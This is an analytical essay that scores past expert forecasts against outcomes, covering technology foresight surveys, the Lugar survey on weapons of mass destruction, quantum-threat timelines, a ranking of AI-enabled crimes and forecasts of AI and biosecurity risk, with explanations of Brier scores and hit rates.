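All the percentages in the table except STAR21's leave out developments that the forecasters never mentioned. A hit rate is a kind of precision, in the sense used for lists of software weaknesses, and doesn't measure recall, the share of important developments that the forecasters named.

Suppose 20 developments turn out to matter. One panel names ten, and nine happen, so its hit rate is 90 per cent and its recall, the share of the 20 that it named, is 45 per cent. Another panel names 40, and 16 happen, so its hit rate is 40 per cent and its recall is 80 per cent. A company choosing a single product to develop might prefer the first panel, but a security agency that wants to avoid surprises would learn more from the second if it had the resources to monitor all 40 developments.

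This helps explain why computing can look like the most predictable field in Albright's review and the least predictable in STAR21's. Albright's raters scored the items on an existing list. Kott and Perconti quote his explanation that by 1967 computers and communications were already showing sustained growth in capability and falling costs. Anyone who extended those trends would do well, but forecasters could not tell from price trends what people would do with cheap computers. The STAR21 committees were right about processing speed and too cautious about memory, and they missed the Web, search engines and the security problems that came with connecting everything. A panel could forecast network capacity quite accurately and still leave out most of what attackers would use networks for.

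The STAR21 review lists 34 topics that the committees foresaw or underestimated and about 24 that they missed, which gives a very rough recall of just under 60 per cent. The entire internet counts as one or two omissions in that figure, the same as fibre-optic lasers. The reviewers had no fixed list of important developments and named whatever occurred to them after reading the forecasts, so a more thorough reviewer would have found more omissions and produced a lower figure.

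Kott and Perconti did not count the important developments that the forecasts missed, and they call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. They write that a country that fails to anticipate an important weapon could face a catastrophic surprise. Researchers could measure omissions more fairly by asking specialists who have not seen the forecasts to list and weight the most important developments of the period. A second group would then check how many of these the forecasters had named. Japan's long series of surveys would be a good place to start, since Yokoo acknowledges that they omitted some important technologies.

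### If prediction is not the point

Many people who run foresight exercises think that scoring forecasts for accuracy misses the purpose of their work. Kerstin Cuhls called it "nonsense". According to Kott and Perconti, Rowe and Wright argued in 2011 that accuracy may not be a good benchmark, and that the consensus people reach while making a forecast may be worth more than the forecast. In *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, Yokoo and Okuwada (2012) similarly value the surveys for suggesting possible directions for technology, and want them to offer more opportunities to build agreement about a desirable future.

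If several companies must adopt the same standard before any of them can sell a product, a survey that gets them to choose one can be useful even if another choice would have been slightly better. But when the choice itself matters, a wrong one does more harm if everyone follows it. Without a shared agenda, ten laboratories might pursue six approaches to a security problem. An agenda that persuades all ten to pursue the same approach helps only if that approach works.

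If foresight builds consensus, as its defenders claim, participants' answers should move closer together. Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025) examined five national surveys in Japan, Germany, Britain and Russia in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*. To their surprise, answers in most cases varied more in the second round than in the first. In Japan's tenth survey, however, the range of expected dates narrowed for about half of the topics, so whether foresight builds consensus seems to depend on the survey and the question.

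If foresight improves policy, it should have changed identifiable decisions. In *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, Yoda (2012) interviewed and surveyed experts who had taken part in five Japanese exercises between 1996 and 2007 about the exercises' effect on policy. This is a sensible first step, but experts who gave their time to an exercise may want to believe that it mattered, and few of them were present when ministries set their budgets. Budget records from before and after an exercise would be stronger evidence, especially if they showed money moving towards topics that officials had not already planned to support.

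Lyons and colleagues report that STAR21 contributed to the Army's main planning document for science and technology and made defence officials and congressional staff more aware of the subject. The scientists they interviewed said they already knew the trends in their own fields, but thought such studies worth doing because they could use them to justify their plans and budgets to the Army's leaders. This shows that the study had influence, but not that the Army spent its money better. A study that mainly helps laboratories defend existing plans could make it harder to move money to something new.

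High realization rates don't show that a panel is reliable either, because a forecast may come true when governments and companies act on it. Yokoo found that topics with low importance ratings generally had low realization rates. The experts may have recognised which technologies had a future, or funding may have followed their ratings. The German repeat of Japan's 1992 survey offers a way to separate these explanations, because respondents in the two countries rated the importance of some technologies very differently. If each country was first to develop the technologies its own respondents had rated higher, the surveys may have influenced development, though national priorities that predated both surveys could produce the same pattern.

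Some say foresight is meant to prepare people for the unexpected, which sets a stricter test for forecasts. Somebody must have named the danger, or something similar enough that the same precautions would help. The dates can be wrong, and a warning can be worthwhile even if the danger never arrives. By that standard, STAR21's committees did little harm by wrongly predicting a battle-control language, but they failed seriously by leaving out information security.

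## Dated threat forecasts compared with events

Most of the technology forecasts above came without probabilities, so graders could only judge how far each had come true. Some panels have estimated the percentage chance that a particular threat would occur by a particular year. Such forecasts are more useful for dividing a budget, and in principle anyone can score them. But most of the threats are rare, so the scores mean little without many forecasts.

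### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible forecaster scores 1, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. Suppose a panel gives three attacks chances of 80, 30 and 10 per cent. If only the first happens, the squared differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and the score is about 0.05. If only the third happens, they are 0.64, 0.09 and 0.81, and the score is about 0.51.

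Under this measure, if an event's real chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q, so a forecaster gains nothing on average by exaggerating a threat or playing it down.

One event is weak evidence about a forecast of a rare attack. If one panel puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, another puts it at 2 per cent, and the attack doesn't happen, the first panel's squared error is a hundred times larger (0.04 against 0.0004), but the outcome favours the second panel by only about 1.2 to 1. This is because it had an 80 per cent chance if the first panel was right and a 98 per cent chance if the second was. A reader who started with no preference between the forecasts should now be about 55 per cent confident in the lower one. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 15 unrelated threats, each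 with the same pair of forecasts and none leading to an attack. If the attack had happened, it would have favoured the first panel by ten to one.

### The Lugar survey

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) contains forecasts of attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. They included former defence secretaries, weapons inspectors and nuclear scientists.

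| Type of attack | Five years: median (mean) | Ten years: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Biological terrorism with numerous deaths | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Chemical terrorism with numerous deaths | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| "Dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

None of these attacks happened within ten years, on an ordinary reading of the questions. The nearest case was the sarin attack that killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, but Western governments blamed the Syrian state, and Lugar had asked only about terrorists.

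The ten-year medians have a Brier score of 0.066. A sceptic who gave each attack a 2 per cent chance would have scored 0.0004. If the four risks were independent, the medians imply a 33 per cent chance that none of the attacks would happen, compared with 92 per cent for the sceptic. The absence of attacks therefore favours the sceptic by less than three to one, and by less still if the risks rise and fall together. The highest five-year median put the chance of an attack at one in four, so a 2010 without attacks would not have proved the five-year estimates wrong. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, had suggested four years after the survey that 2010 would have to be gruesome for those estimates to be valid.

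Lugar also estimated a combined risk of as much as 50 per cent over five years and 70 per cent over ten. He warned that simply compounding the four medians would not produce this estimate, because the risks were not independent. Compounding them as if they were independent gives 48 and 67 per cent, almost the same as his figures. If the same groups might attempt several kinds of attack, the combined risk implied by the medians would be lower.

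The survey's forecasts of how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons are better evidence of bias. The median respondent expected two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea tested its first device in October 2006, and no other country followed within the twenty years. Of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question, only three had expected fewer than two new nuclear states, and the other 60 all forecast too many. Some of the gap may be due to sanctions, sabotage and diplomacy that the specialists' own warnings encouraged, so it doesn't prove that they misjudged the danger as it stood in 2005.

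Lugar had a stake in the subject because he and the former senator Sam Nunn had created the American programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Nunn was also one of the 85 respondents. More than a quarter of the respondents named that programme or one of its aims as the top priority, and none thought their country spent too much on preventing the spread of weapons. Lugar acknowledged that the survey was not a scientific poll of the field.

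Others later used the survey's numbers less carefully. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) collected citations of the survey, including a 2005 paper by Pinker on the costs and benefits of defence. Pinker's paper reported a 29.2 per cent chance of a nuclear attack "on the United States", although Lugar had asked about an explosion anywhere in the world. It also used the mean, which a few extreme answers had pulled well above the median. Four of the 79 respondents had put the ten-year risk at 100 per cent, and theirs are the only nuclear forecasts in the survey that a decade without an attack can refute outright.

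### When quantum computers will break encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects much of the internet's traffic. Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that serves the financial industry, has published a yearly survey of experts on when such a machine will exist. The 26 experts from universities and industry surveyed for Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* gave the highest estimates so far.

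| Edition | Experts | Chance within 5 years (upper reading) | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 11% | Up to 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 14% | 19–34% |
| 2025 | 26 | – | 28–49% |

The ranges in the last column arise because each expert picks a band of probabilities rather than a single number, so they don't measure disagreement. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, averaged the tops of the bands for an "optimistic" reading and the bottoms for a "pessimistic" one. The headline of a news article, *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*, gives only the upper figure. The article also reports that half of the 2025 respondents put the ten-year chance at roughly 50 per cent or higher.

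The estimates should rise slightly every year even if nothing happens, because each edition's ten-year window ends a year later. In the 2024 edition, the upper estimate was 14 per cent at five years and 34 per cent at ten, a difference of about four points per year. The moving window could therefore account for the rise from 31 to 34 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but the rise to 49 per cent a year later is far larger.

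The panel also shrank from 32 people to 26, but departures alone can't explain the jump in its average. Even if all 26 had been on the 2024 panel and the six who left had all answered zero, the 26 would have averaged only 42 per cent in 2024. Either some experts raised their estimates or the organisers recruited experts who gave higher ones, and only comparing the same people's answers in both years could show which.

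Experts had reasons to change their minds. Google announced its Willow chip in December 2024, the month Mosca and Piani published the 2024 edition. According to KPMG's *Q-Day* (2026), Willow achieved exponential error suppression, meaning that errors fell steeply as engineers used more qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) to protect each piece of information. Better algorithms also reduced the estimated number of qubits needed to break a standard 2,048-bit RSA key. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated 20 million imperfect qubits in 2019, and Gidney cut that to under a million in 2025. Willow has 105, so the engineering gap is still enormous.

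By early December 2026, nobody had publicly demonstrated a quantum computer able to break this encryption. The five-year forecast periods in the first two editions have ended, but none of the ten-year periods has, and the latest runs into the mid-2030s. It may also be hard to tell whether the forecasts came true, because a government that built such a machine would have good reason to hide it. A mathematical discovery could also make the encryption unsafe without a quantum computer, so the panel might be right to recommend replacing the encryption even if its forecasts about the machine are wrong.

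Both the panel and its organisers may lean towards early dates. The experts are leaders in quantum research and business, and in Tichy's technology surveys the people who said they knew a subject best were the most optimistic about it. Mosca co-founded evolutionQ, which conducts the survey. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that evolutionQ sells products and services for the switch to quantum-safe encryption, but readers can't tell from this how much to adjust the figures.

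### A ranking of AI-enabled crimes

In February 2019, 31 people met for two days at University College London to rank the crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen were academics, ten worked for police, defence or other public bodies, and seven came from companies. They gave no probabilities or dates, so their ranking cannot be given a Brier score, but half of the 15 years have passed and some of the crimes are now familiar.

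Groups of four to six delegates sorted the crimes by harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. The organisers standardised the averages and scored each crime by the lower of two sums: achievability plus difficulty of defeat, or harm plus profit. A crime that was very easy to commit could therefore still rank low if the delegates thought it did little harm. There were only six groups, so each crime had at most six separate judgments on each measure.

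They placed six crimes in the top band:

- Faked audio and video of real people
- Driverless vehicles as weapons
- Phishing messages tailored to each victim
- Disruption of systems that AI controls
- Large-scale blackmail
- Fake news written by AI

Faked audio and video, which ranked first overall, was a good choice. In early 2024, for example, criminals used a faked video conference to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Driverless vehicles look like a worse choice so far, since no well-known terrorist attack has used one, but the forecast period runs to 2034.

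The delegates seem to have rated AI-driven cyberattacks too low. They chose the middle band because they weren't sure such attacks were achievable. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks* now forecasts that advanced AI will favour attackers in the near term by reducing the time, skill and effort an attack requires.

The ranked list also had no entry for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* describes a study in which researchers collected 3,512 such images from one dark-web forum and judged 90 per cent of them realistic enough for the law to treat them like real ones. It also reports offenders using fake explicit images of children for blackmail. The closest entry on the workshop's list was large-scale blackmail, for which the organisers mentioned fabricated evidence. The workshop's rating scales may have made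 the rest of the threat harder to notice, because delegates generally rated crimes against single victims below diffuse harms to large groups. They put AI-assisted stalking in the lowest band for that reason.

The organisers acknowledged that current events, including worries about election interference, had shaped the results. A news story that broke during the workshop reinforced the delegates' view that AI-written fake news was achievable.

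An organiser could turn the top few crimes into questions with deadlines so that others can score such judgments later. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) did this for one threat, collecting 327 forecasts from 67 people on whether such an attack would hit critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. Someone still had to decide what counted as "AI-enabled" and "significant".

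### How fast AI would improve

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to score because developers publish test results within months. These forecasts matter for security because the same capabilities can help attackers. Several of the studies also compared specialists with superforecasters, generalists chosen for their record of accurate forecasts on many questions.

The largest such comparison began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. On four AI results, these are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

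| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these predictions give Brier scores of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. However, every event in the question set happened, which favours whoever gave higher probabilities.

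The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

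Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of later AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, found by its AI agents (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*). Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32 per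 cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent that September.

Todd chose which forecasts to review, and he had some reason to notice those that were too slow, because he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he included his own failures and credits forecasters with correctly expecting little effect on employment and economic output so far.

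Another group did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. The group's largest miss was on the test most relevant to security, Cybench, which measures hacking skills. The median forecast there was 20 percentage points too low.

### Biological risk, on paper and in the laboratory

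The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters how AI would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent for 2028, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

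Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A policymaker who used the 0.3 per cent figure because the condition seemed years away would soon have been using the wrong figure. The error in timing mattered more than any likely disagreement over whether the baseline should be 0.2 or 0.4 per cent.

A later experiment gave the opposite result. A non-profit organisation, Active Site, randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks within eight weeks:

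| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, the actual results amount to five successes without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but a success rate of 27 per cent would have meant about 20 successes. Virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they forgot how hard it had been to learn. However, there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

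Doing well on a written test and helping a beginner through weeks of practical work are different abilities, and forecasters can underestimate one while overestimating the other. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence of what newer models can do. After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and their answers moved closer together.

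### Forecasts still open

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts, whom it surveys roughly every month alongside superforecasters and the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth survey round, from May and June 2026, whose topics included cybercrime.

Americans reported nearly $21 billion in online crime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If losses kept growing at the 2022–2025 rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, more than either forecast. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth, but extending the trend did well in the 2022 tournament, so it is a sensible benchmark for their forecasts. The first comparison can be made when the FBI publishes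 its 2026 total. Reported losses also depend on how many victims come forward, so a higher total wouldn't necessarily mean more crime.

Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on its exact wording. The same panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released the models, so the forecast remains open. The suspension would have matched a broader forecast of government intervention.

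The most serious forecasts are the hardest to test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of a 0.3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. If none occurs by then, that outcome will have been only 1.03 times as likely under this estimate as under one ten times higher. The probabilities that Saeri and colleagues collected for harm up to 2030 are also unresolved, and one of their participants thought cyberattacks already did more than enough damage each year to count as catastrophic.

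### Experts against superforecasters

Neither experts nor superforecasters have been consistently more accurate. In the comparisons below, the experts always expected more technical progress, or more benefit from it, than the superforecasters did, so whether the experts were more accurate depended on how fast the technology moved.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
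| Average probability of the four AI results | 24.6% | 9.7% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |
| Novices completing the laboratory tasks with AI | 40% (virologists) | 16% | 5.2% |

In every row, both groups erred in the same direction, so the average of their forecasts would not have been more accurate than the closer forecast.

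In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the worst long-term risks. A security agency therefore can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose estimates for 2100 to believe.

### Do panels overstate attacks and understate progress?

These cases suggest that panels overstate rare attacks and understate fast technical progress, though some of that pattern would appear even if every forecast were sound.

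If a panel correctly gives 100 unrelated attacks a 20 per cent chance each, about 80 of them will not happen. Anyone who examines one of those 80 alone will probably think the warning was exaggerated. Forecasts of when a milestone will arrive have the opposite problem, because an early review makes the panel seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. If a panel correctly gives 100 milestones an even chance of arriving by 2032, and 20 arrive by 2026, a reviewer in 2026 will find that all 20 came before the panel's median date. The reviewer can't count the milestones that will miss that date, because they haven't arrived yet. The forecasts about the virology test and the Millennium Prize problem both have this weakness.

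Early arrivals can't explain the whole AI result, because they don't skew forecasts of a test score on a fixed date, and many of those were also too low. But one burst of progress raised scores on nearly all the tests, so the AI forecasts are not many separate pieces of evidence. The four Lugar forecasts share causes in a similar way. The evidence for the pattern may amount to only two or three independent cases.

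The pattern also has clear exceptions. Forecasters expected too much of climate technology and of AI in the laboratory, and one group predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly. The forecasts about nuclear states fit the pattern best, but they concern the spread of weapons rather than attacks.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts that are well calibrated on everyday questions may therefore be poorly calibrated on the questions a security funder cares about.

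In a fair test, researchers would choose the panels and questions before anyone knows the answers, then score every question, including those about events that never happen. The 2022 tournament comes close. Its next large set of answers is due in 2030, including questions on the use of nuclear weapons and on international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such emergencies by then, so that forecast should be easier to judge than one about a catastrophe that nearly everyone thinks unlikely.
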